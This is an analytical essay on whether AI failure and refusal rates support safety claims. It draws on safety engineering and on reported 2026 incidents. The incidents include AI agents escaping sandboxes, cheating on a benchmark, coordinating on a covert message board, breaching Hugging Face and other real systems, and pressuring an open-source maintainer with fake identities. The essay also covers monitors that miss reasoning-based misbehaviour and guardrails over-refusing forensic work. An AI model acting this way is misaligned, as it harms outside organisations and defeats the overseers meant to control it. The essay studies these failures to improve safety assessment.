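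The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises, had left the machines connected. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was available for about an hour and was installed by 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then concluded that it was real and stopped.

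Models in a capture-the-flag exercise are instructed to attack, and nobody had told these models which systems were off limits. On this account, they did their assigned work on systems where it was harmful. A refusal test wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the request was legitimate and a model that declined it would have lost marks for over-refusal.

The 0.004 per cent breach rate is weak evidence about safety because it is the share of runs with a live connection multiplied by the share of those connected runs that end in a breach. The rate would be the same if all 141,006 runs were connected and Claude behaved well in nearly every one, or if only 30 were connected and Claude broke into something in one out of five. In the second case, the model is dangerous wherever somebody leaves a connection open.

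AISI deliberately left internet access on, so its test gives some idea of how large r can be. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. That is about 5,000 times the overall rate from Anthropic's review. The comparison is rough, since AISI set a different task and counted unsuccessful attacks as well as breaches. Still, the rate in Anthropic's review was probably low more because the setting was rarely wrong than because the models behaved well when it was wrong.

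The figure also depends on what the denominator includes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed in September that the first search had missed a set of transcripts. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. Seven runs in 481 million is one in 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure, although Anthropic now knew of more victims. Those transcripts are a poor denominator because many had nothing to do with cyberattacks and some recorded only part of a run. Anthropic gave these counts to describe its searches, not as a safety claim, but someone could easily have used them to calculate a reassuring rate.

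Anthropic also had to find the incidents itself, so a rate based on complaints from victims would have been zero. By the end of July it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the attack.

### Capability as the source of danger

The incident that prompted Anthropic's search began with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 very difficult hacking tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how OpenAI's agents came to attack another company while working on the benchmark.

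Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. It could install software only through an internal package service, which was connected to the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and got online through it. They also used it as a message board, although they were supposed to work separately. Some looked for the benchmark's answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no tampering with the public models it hosts.

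Nobody asked the agents to do this, and OpenAI describes their behaviour as misaligned. But escaping the sandbox took skill as well as a willingness to cheat. A weaker model with the same willingness would have stayed inside, failed its task and harmed nobody, so it would have been less reliable but safer. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, but any record the sandbox had of containing earlier models became less relevant as models grew more skilled.

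Persistence mattered as well as skill. Before the incident, 198 of the tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the break-in were among them. Agents that used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning were mainly responsible. In ordinary work, developers want a model to keep trying when a problem is hard, and this persistence usually raises its scores.

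The benchmark score would not have revealed the attack either. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They continued, in many cases for days, because they had read online that the benchmark also checks whether a solver used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this and would have accepted the flags they already had, so attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

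People at OpenAI had some of the information they needed to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the package service and caused an outage. The staff who responded removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the message board. Their leaders didn't know the board existed or grasp what the communication between agents meant, and OpenAI resumed the tests. By 8 July, the agents had set up a new board and were online again. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert.

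Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) correctly reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. But different teams at OpenAI had different information, and the gaps were between teams, as in the early missile projects.

OpenAI also had software that monitored a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. A high detection rate on the reasoning a monitor reads offers no protection in tests it isn't connected to.

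### Harmless parts that combine

An attacker could spread the permissible steps of an attack over several sessions or accounts, as OpenAI concedes in the Astra card. Most of the card's failure rates describe a single response, task or conversation, so they can't measure this risk.

Something similar happened among OpenAI's own agents. Their message board started on 12 May, when one agent left a note asking others for a missing file. The note by itself was hardly alarming. But over the following weeks, agents used the board to share discoveries and continue one another's work, and by July they were dividing up the labour. According to OpenAI, working together made them far more capable than any single agent.

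When agents share what they find, a low individual failure rate can still lead to many failures. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If they work separately, one gets out on average. If they share what they find, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one finds a way out, and then all 1,000 can use it. The expected number that get out rises from one to 632, even though the rate for an agent working alone is still 0.1 per cent.

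In one exchange on the board, an agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had concluded that it probably lacked permission. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took the message as authorisation and went ahead. Developers would want an agent to pause for permission, so a test that ended at the pause would have recorded good behaviour. The harm came from treating another agent's message as permission, which a test of one agent at a time would be unlikely to reveal.

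Some agents declined to take part. One called the break-in clearly unethical and left. Counting their refusals would have lowered the average failure rate, but the other agents continued without them.

Several of the steps in this example were break-ins in their own right, so it does not purely show harm arising from harmless parts. Work can also pass between runs when the agents are not part of the same company's experiment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. The agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The usual bounds on a failure rate assume that runs are independent, which these were not.

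### Safeguards that cause harm

After Hugging Face discovered the intruder, it wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the attack had touched. In its disclosure, Hugging Face says its staff first tried leading models through commercial services. The analysis involved submitting large quantities of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

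The OpenAI agents that carried out the attack had reduced refusals. Models with full refusals turned down requests from the people investigating those agents. At the time, Hugging Face didn't know whose models were behind the attack.

These guardrails probably worked as designed. A typical test would class a request full of attack code from an unknown person as harmful, so blocking it would raise the refusal rate. A test of over-refusal could reveal the problem, but only if it included real forensic work among the legitimate requests. Even then, an average could hide it. If 100 out of 100,000 legitimate security requests come from people dealing with a break-in, a filter that blocks only those 100 has an over-refusal rate of 0.1 per cent, even though it fails everyone with an emergency.

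Developers tend to treat refusal as the safe default, as the reactor's programmers treated holding the controls steady. This is reasonable when the person asking can wait or get help elsewhere. But for a company with an intruder in its systems, delay is dangerous because the intruder may still be copying data or moving to other machines.

It is less clear how much harm the refusals did. Hugging Face doesn't report that they made the damage worse, and says its agents did in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. In the engineers' terms, the refusals created a hazard, but there is no evidence that it led to a loss. Hugging Face had the expertise and hardware to run a large model itself, which a small business or a hospital might not. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When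 the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary for security professionals, advises defenders to plan for such refusals.

Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Removing them would be a poor remedy, since actual attackers would benefit too. The guardrails had no information about who was asking. OpenAI (2026) has since brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which lets approved security teams use its models for defence. That should help Hugging Face next time, but it won't help a victim who has never heard of the programme when a break-in starts.

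### How well do these cases fit Leveson's distinction?

In Leveson's reactor accident, every component met its requirements. Anthropic came close to reading the attacks of 2026 in the same way. In July, it judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (The harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) The models had false information about where they were, and Anthropic thought they had arguably drawn a reasonable conclusion from it.

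By September, Anthropic had changed its view and found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said. In one experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during its attack, one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of these outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly done so for only about 1 per cent during the attack itself.

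AISI's testers ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise.

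In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack by replaying it in a simulation. They edited the summary that Mythos 5 used as its memory of earlier work to say, in various ways, that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and then let the model continue. Anthropic ran similar replays of its own incident.

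| Replay of Mythos 5 | Change to what the model saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stronger signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted about as often |
| Anthropic | A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
| Anthropic | A reminder of the task's scope, just before the next action | Stopped in 90% of replays |
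| Anthropic | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of replays |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider | Attacked in every replay |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | The same edits and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Attacked in 3 of 25 replays |

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked just as often. So failure to recognize what the target was can't fully explain the attacks. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked, though the researchers suspect that this was partly because it more often noticed that it might be in an alignment test.

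The two sets of replays seem to conflict, because an unambiguous statement stopped Mythos 5 in one and not in the other. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic placed its statement in the latest output, immediately before the model acted, while the AISI researchers put theirs in a summary of past work. Anthropic's results with the reminder also suggest that information loses its effect after a few turns of the model's own activity. Neither group tested this explanation across both incidents, and the incidents differ in other ways. All of the replays were also simulations, and the models may have suspected this.

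Whether this behaviour counts as a failure depends on the requirements. The prompts in Anthropic's incidents did not limit where the models could look for the flag. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone either, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. That means AISI was assuming a requirement, and Leveson's definition of failure includes assumed requirements, so the models failed by that standard. The internet connection in Anthropic's tests was also a failure, because nobody intended it to be there. These incidents were therefore not accidents without failure. The refusals that Hugging Face met are closer to the reactor example, if the guardrails were working as their designers specified.

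Leveson's argument still explains much about the attacks, because no single failure was enough to cause them. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended, regardless of how the models reasoned. The open connection would also have done little damage if the models had stopped at the first sign of a real target. Only the research model stopped after realising its mistake, and that may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most replays.

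The design of the tests also contributed. OpenAI's agents were stuck on tasks that no model had solved, and some of AISI's prompts mistakenly led agents to think that there was no permitted solution. Anthropic admits that before these incidents it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its limits. Impossible tasks don't fully explain the behaviour, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. But a failure rate from solvable tasks, even if accurate, can be a poor guide to what a model does when it can't find a permitted solution.

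### Would the usual safeguards have helped?

One important defense of the published rates is that these attacks involved no public product. OpenAI had reduced its models' tendency to refuse cyber requests, and both Anthropic and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block them. Testers do this to measure what a model can do at its most dangerous. OpenAI later found that its production instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test. Anthropic concluded that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth.

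The incidents therefore show that the rates published for products support only a narrow claim, though they don't refute those rates. Testing is also a use of the model. It starts before release and can harm outsiders, as customers' use can. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected. A refusal rate measured with every safeguard on doesn't help in judging an environment where people have deliberately turned the safeguards off.

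The safeguards may also be less independent than they look. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled them too. Järviniemi and colleagues warn of the same problem.

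Multiplying the failure rates of two safety layers underestimates the risk if the layers tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose that a model acts harmfully in 1 per cent of tasks, and that a monitor misses 5 per cent of harmful actions in tests. If these failures are independent, harm gets through in 0.05 per cent of tasks, or one in 2,000. But if the reasoning behind the model's harmful actions also causes the monitor to miss half of them, harm gets through in one task in 200. Both measured rates could be correct for the tests that produced them, and the combined estimate would still be ten times too low.

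## When does a failure rate belong in a safety claim?

Engineers in several industries argue that a system is safe by combining the failure rates of its separate layers of protection. A chemical plant, for example, may have a valve that cuts off the feed when the pressure rises too high. The owner can hardly call the plant safe without knowing how often that valve would fail to close when needed. Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety is compatible with this kind of argument, but it raises the question of which rates belong in the argument and what else must be true before they count.

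### Integrity levels

Engineers call the study of such protective devices functional safety, and its main international standard is IEC 61508. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, describes the usual procedure. Analysts identify the hazards and decide how much risk from each one is tolerable. If the risk is higher than that, designers add a safety function to reduce it, such as an automatic shutdown, and set it a target called a safety integrity level, or SIL. Each level is a range for the probability that the function fails when something calls on it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give these ranges:

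| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a vessel would reach a dangerous level once in ten years, and the people responsible will tolerate a burst once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system has to make bursts 2,000 times rarer, so it may fail on at most 0.05 per cent of demands, which puts it in SIL 3. The failure rate is evidence of safety here because the analysts based its limit on how often a burst could be tolerated.

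Engineers can estimate the probability of hardware failure from measured rates of random breakdown. Software faults are systematic, so developers of safety software reach a given safety integrity level (SIL) through what Khlaaf calls production excellence. Higher levels require more rigorous methods of design, analysis and testing. A SIL 3 label on a program therefore mainly describes how people built it.

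Khlaaf thinks neither route works well for machine learning. Statistics on random breakdowns don't reveal design flaws, and many of the methods that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as static analysis and formal proof, don't carry over to learned models. Developers design the training process, but that doesn't determine what the model learns.

Khlaaf goes further, calling it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures. That seems too strong, because the randomness can come from the demands on the software, as it did with the low-oil signals in the reactor example. A refusal rate can be meaningful in the same way, but it then measures the model and its traffic together, so it changes when the traffic does.

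### Targets for whole aircraft

Aviation has gone furthest in setting numerical targets. According to Leveson, designers of commercial aircraft identify the hazards, trace each to the components involved, and give every component a reliability target so that the whole aircraft meets the failure rates the US Federal Aviation Administration requires. The agency certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that it approves software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

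Bloomfield and Rushby define a system's safety as its reliability with respect to critical failures, for which aviation's target is about one in a billion flight hours. This makes safety a kind of reliability, which sounds like the view that Leveson rejects, but the whole figure depends on which failures people decide are critical. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures of modern aircraft to this stage, where people check that the safety requirements cover the hazards. Their main example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight control program, MCAS, could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The designers had not dealt properly with that hazard, and making the program fail less often would not have fixed the problem.

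### The conditions for a legitimate rate

The engineers' reasoning fits into a short formula. For one hazard and two layers of protection,

expected harm per year = D × p₁ × p₂ × S

Here D is the number of dangerous demands in a year, p₁ is the share that the first safeguard misses, p₂ is the share of those misses that the second safeguard also misses, and S is the average harm from each demand that gets past both. A published failure rate is at most one of these terms. It supports a claim about safety under six conditions:

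1. Somebody has named the hazard before choosing the test, because the formula covers one hazard at a time and a hazard that nobody listed adds nothing to the total.
2. The rate belongs to a safeguard that controls that hazard.
3. The number of demands is known, at least roughly.
4. The layers fail independently, or somebody has measured how often they fail together.
5. The conditions of use stay close to those of the test.
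6. The claim takes account of how bad each failure would be.

Commercial aviation met the fifth condition for a long time. Its designs changed slowly, so records from old aircraft were a good guide to new ones. Leveson notes that accident rates rose on aircraft with new technology such as fly-by-wire controls, and that pilots began to make different kinds of mistakes. AI developers now replace their flagship models several times a year.

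Suppose, for example, that a chatbot receives 10,000 dangerous requests a year. The model fails to refuse 2 per cent of them, or 200, and a separate monitor misses 5 per cent of those, so ten requests a year get harmful answers. The two layers reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. But if the monitor misses half of those 200 requests, 100 get through and the factor is only 100.

The monitor's own test score might be the same in both cases. Suppose the developer tested it on all 10,000 requests, including the 9,800 that the model refuses anyway. If the monitor missed 100 of the 200 requests that the model doesn't refuse and 400 of the others, its miss rate would be 500 in 10,000, or 5 per cent. The developer would publish 2 per cent and 5 per cent, and a reader would multiply them to get 10 events, when the true number would be 100. To avoid this, the developer has to test the monitor on requests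 that got past the model. If nobody has done so, a reader can safely conclude from the 2 per cent only that no more than 200 requests get past both the model and the monitor.

Safety layers often fail together. Nuclear engineers could treat their barriers as independent because they worked on different physical principles, but Leveson writes that replacing physical devices with software invalidates that assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that a separately developed second component makes a system more reliable, but they say it is very hard to show by how much. The problem is worse if the second layer is another copy of the same model. Singhal (2026) points out in *The Conscience Fallacy* that such copies share their defects and so can fail together, which reliability engineers call common-mode failure.

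The Astra system card contains an example of layers whose failure rates can't simply be multiplied. OpenAI tested its agents on office tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions telling the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval. The table shows how often the agents made unauthorised transactions.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy | Reduction factor |
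|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% | 5.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% | 1.6 |

If the policy had worked as well on Astra as it did on Sol, Astra's rate would have been about 1.3 per cent, less than a third of the actual rate. Astra probably already avoided many of the mistakes that the policy prevented in Sol. The policy is also just text that the model reads, so it is hardly a separate layer.

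The formula is just as sensitive to D and S. S is easy to get wrong. The average harm across all dangerous requests could be too low a value, because the requests that get past two safeguards may well come from the most skilled people, who can do the most damage with an answer.

Even with every term correct, engineers can't calculate whether ten events a year is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West discuss Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered probabilistic risk analysis. Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should be no greater than the risks people normally accept in daily life, about one death a year for every 10,000 people. But he also thought that in a democracy, technologists should only supply the numbers, and society should decide what to tolerate.

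How much failure society tolerates can differ greatly between technologies. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have taken it upon themselves to decide what is tolerable. The complaint fits the Astra release, where OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. A government could still set a limit.

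### Is an attack success rate a reliability figure?

Reliability is a probability under stated conditions, and an attacker chooses many of those conditions. If one user of the invented chatbot found a wording that gets past both safeguards and sent 500 requests with it, the chatbot would give about 510 harmful answers that year instead of ten, even though both safeguards performed as measured on everyone else's requests.

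Engineers usually treat attacks as a security problem. Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming its environment, and security as preventing the environment, often an adversary in it, from harming the system. A jailbreak is a security problem because somebody manipulates the model, and also a safety problem because the manipulation leads to other people being harmed.

Khlaaf advises starting with a safety assessment and analyzing attackers within it, since one can treat a threat as a type of hazard. Security methods alone tend to protect the system's own data and operation, and their threat severity scores can be quite subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby also want to join the two analyses, and quote the slogan "if it's not secure it's not safe" from British government guidance.

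Singhal distinguishes security from safety in three ways:

- People measure safety against the risk that society will tolerate, and security against a policy that the system's owner wrote.
- Safety concerns the whole system, including its users and their foreseeable misuse, while security often protects the boundary of one component.
- Work on safety can stop, at least for a while, when the remaining risk is tolerable, but an adversary who adapts never gives security such a resting point.

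Singhal argues that, by these tests, AI companies' safety frameworks mostly provide security. They keep a model within limits its developer set. Singhal compares this to a gun locked in a safe, which is secure because nobody unauthorised can use it. For a society to be safe from guns, people must not shoot one another, and that depends on laws, training and social norms.

The comparison fits many attack success rates. If a test counts any breach of a company's content rules as a success, the rate measures how well the company enforces those rules, and some breaches may hurt nobody. But a developer can choose a criterion closer to harm, such as whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. Singhal accepts that the distinctions are not fixed and that security measures such as restricting a model's tools can reduce real risk. So an attack success rate can be evidence about a safeguard,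 as long as it isn't used to forecast how often harm will occur.

Nuclear engineers can't list everything that might strike a reactor, so they agree on the worst events they consider credible, such as the largest plausible tsunami, and design the plant to withstand them. Bloomfield and Rushby call these design basis events, and the security equivalent is a design basis threat. A developer could similarly report that a safeguard withstood attackers with a stated level of skill, knowledge of the defences and number of attempts. This conditional reliability figure would support the claim that the product resists attackers up to that strength, but it wouldn't give a yearly number of harmful events, because nobody knows how many stronger attackers there are. It would also go out of date as attackers improved.

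Bloomfield and Rushby warn that choosing the credible events is difficult, and that for AI it may be hard to list enough of them. Still, a claim that names an attacker is easier to argue about than one that gives only a percentage. A critic can object that real criminals would make 10,000 attempts while the testers made 200, and the developer can then run the larger test.

### The defenders of reliability

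Several writers think that AI developers need more reliability engineering. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, a textbook, recommends counting "nines of reliability". Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a study guide to the book, gives the formula

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

where p is the reliability and k is the number of nines. A system that works 99 per cent of the time has two nines and fails on average once in 100 operations, and each further nine makes failures ten times rarer. (SIL 2 corresponds to between two and three nines.)

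This scale makes improvements near 100 per cent easier to see. Astra's score against indirect prompt injection rose by only three and a half points, from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, but in nines it rose from 1.4 to 2.7. A developer who thinks in nines is also less likely to treat 99 per cent as nearly finished when the product handles millions of requests.

Leveson would object that the nines measure how reliably a system does whatever its specification asks for. Hugging Face staff needed help with real attack code during a break-in, so another nine of refusal would not have helped them and might have made things worse. Hendrycks's chapter on the nines also says that competent risk management must consider rare, high-impact events, and it lists Leveson's book among its references.

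*Ensuring AI’s trustworthiness*, an article on the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposes to apply the standard measures of reliability engineering to AI. One is the mean time between failures. Another is the bathtub curve, a graph of failure rates over a product's life. The rate is high at first while people find the defects, then low and steady, and it rises again when parts wear out. The article gives an AI example for each phase:

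- an early failure, when Microsoft's chatbot Tay began to post offensive messages in 2016
- a random failure, when a self-driving Uber car struck a pedestrian in 2018
- a wear-out failure, when a recommendation system such as YouTube's shows people an ever narrower range of material

The last two examples fit Leveson's argument better than the article's. The article says the Uber crash happened because nobody had trained the system for jaywalkers. This systematic fault would probably recur whenever someone crossed the road in the same way, so an average time between failures would mostly reflect how often the car encountered jaywalkers. The recommendation system may be doing what its designers specified, which was to show people more of what they click on. The article defines failure as underperformance against the intended function, so by that definition the system has arguably not failed.

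The article's practical proposal is sounder. It recommends that governments require reports of AI incidents and find consistent ways to collect and share them. Nobody can calculate a mean time between failures without such records, and aviation depends on them. The article also concedes that reliability engineering is "not a cure-all" for AI safety.

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment have a better reply to Leveson, because their method starts from harm. Starr defined risk analysis as the study of what causes safety risks, how large they are, and how to reduce them. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil, likewise describes a field that studies much more than random breakdowns. The field includes risk assessment and the investigation of accidents and near misses, and it has close links with safety engineering.

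Leveson says numbers would be useful for deciding which hazards to tackle first, but they usually don't exist yet when designers have to make the important choices. She also worries that analysts count only what has already gone wrong. In 1999 a $433 million Titan IV rocket put an $800 million military satellite into a useless orbit. The analysts had considered only problems from earlier launches, so they rated the preparation of constants for the software, which had never caused trouble, as low risk. It turned out to be a critical factor in the loss. This is a fair criticism of much risk assessment in practice, though a good analyst could avoid the mistake by working through every step that the mission depended on.

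In the recent paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton measured the reliability of 15 models on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one that simulates airline customer service. They repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made tools fail on purpose. They found that two years of rapid progress in accuracy had brought only small improvements in overall reliability, although the newest models broke the rules of the airline test much less often.

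Their definitions anticipate several of Leveson's objections. They leave out adversarial attacks and measure reliability only under natural variation and accidental faults, so an attack success rate would not count as a reliability figure for them either. They also keep safety out of the overall reliability score, because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the rest of the time. They calculate the safety score separately as

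safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

with a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. This includes harm, as Leveson would want, but multiplying the two terms can still hide a difference. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 1 per cent. Fortunately the researchers also report the two terms separately.

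One of their reliability measures shows why Leveson would still object. For each task they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average the results across tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. They intend this, because people can plan around predictable failures. But the reactor's computer would also have scored 1, and its consistent response to a low-oil signal caused the accident.

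The researchers warn that high reliability scores don't guarantee safe behaviour, and that developers could use them to justify releasing an agent too early if they treated reliability as a sufficient condition "rather than a necessary one". *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* argues that reliability isn't necessary for safety either. It gives the example of AI weather forecasts in aviation, which can be unreliable without endangering anyone if the system around them stops a bad forecast from leading to a hazard.

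How reliable a component has to be depends on what happens to its mistakes. The Princeton researchers come close to agreeing when they discuss autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks may be useful as a coding assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

### OpenAI's coding simulation

OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's coding work is a good test case for the six conditions, because the tasks are realistic and there is no attacker. OpenAI ran the simulation for Astra and then for GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper model that followed later in September. GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for serious misbehaviour in 50,319 tasks, or 0.083 per cent. This was 36 per cent fewer than the 66 that GPT-5.6 Sol received on the same tasks. The counts are small, so if the flags are independent of one another, the true drop could be anywhere from about 6 to 57 per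 cent.

The flags cover different hazards. In Astra's run, one agent rewrote a deployment script so that it could release unreviewed code. Another set up an hourly helper with every available permission and switched off the requirement for approval. These could lead to very different losses, and the total can fall without each kind becoming rarer. Among the less serious flags for GPT-6 Sol, those for exfiltration (sending data where it shouldn't go) increased while the total fell. A company mainly worried about leaks would need the exfiltration figure.

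The 0.083 per cent figure measures how often the model does something that other safeguards, such as permissions, monitoring and human review, then have to catch. It is not the failure rate of a protective device. In the formula, it helps to determine D, the number of demands on those safeguards. If OpenAI's staff gave the model a million such tasks a year, there would be about 830 demands, and the harm would depend on how many the safeguards missed.

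OpenAI can count the tasks run inside the company, so it can estimate the number of demands there. But the estimate is incomplete, because the simulation used only tasks whose workspace it could reconstruct and replayed only the last turn of each. Customers' tasks and permissions may be quite different. OpenAI itself says that the results are more useful as a signal about the risk of internal use than as a direct measure of safety outside the company, which is right because the test's conditions match only internal use.

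Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because OpenAI used an automated monitor to find the flags. Any misbehaviour that the monitor can't recognise is missing from the 42, and monitoring of real work would also miss it if both have the same blind spots. Multiplying the flag rate by the monitor's miss rate would therefore be the wrong way to estimate the remaining risk.

The comparison between the models also depends on the monitor, because the number of flags is the amount of misbehaviour multiplied by the share that the monitor catches. If the monitor had caught 90 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 57 per cent of GPT-6 Sol's, the flags would have fallen by about 36 per cent with no change in behaviour. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI models, wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less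 misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

Some evidence bears on this worry. OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, so a model that can control that reasoning has a better chance of hiding misbehaviour. OpenAI tested this control by giving models instructions about how to write their reasoning. For reasoning of similar length, GPT-6 Sol followed the instructions in 23.2 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra. A large drop in detection is therefore less plausible for GPT-6 Sol than for Astra, which also had the larger fall in serious flags.

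METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't rule out evasion, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. With that access, an evaluator could plant known examples of serious misbehaviour in the simulated tasks and check whether the monitor catches as many from the new model as from the old one.

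## How does hazard analysis decide which numbers matter?

A failure rate can support a safety claim only if someone has named the hazard it concerns. Hazard analysts first decide what must not happen, then work out how the system could let it happen, and only then choose what to measure. A developer who starts instead with existing tests will mostly name hazards that those tests cover.

In failure mode and effects analysis, one of the older methods, engineers go through a system's parts and ask how each could break and what would follow. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, argue that such methods suited simple machines but overlook hazards that arise when working parts interact. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, treats safety as a problem of control instead. Something has to keep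 the system out of its hazardous states, and the analyst looks for ways in which that control could be inadequate. The method's main guide, the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018), divides the work into four steps:

1. Define the losses, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
2. Model the control structure: who or what gives orders to whom, and what information comes back.
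3. Identify the unsafe control actions, which are orders that would create a hazard if someone gave them, or failed to give them, in particular circumstances.
4. Find the scenarios that could cause those actions.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a small furniture maker gives an AI agent access to its accounts mailbox and bank account. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders, asks the owner to approve each payment and then sends the money.

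The loss is money that the account holder never agreed to spend. The hazard is that a payment leaves the account without the holder's authority. This is not yet a loss, because the bank may still stop or recover the payment. The safety constraint reverses the hazard, so that no payment may leave the account unless the holder has authorised that payee, amount and occasion, and has not since withdrawn the authority. An agent that paid nobody would look perfectly safe by this constraint alone, so the firm would also list a second loss, in which a supplier stops delivering because an approved payment never arrived.

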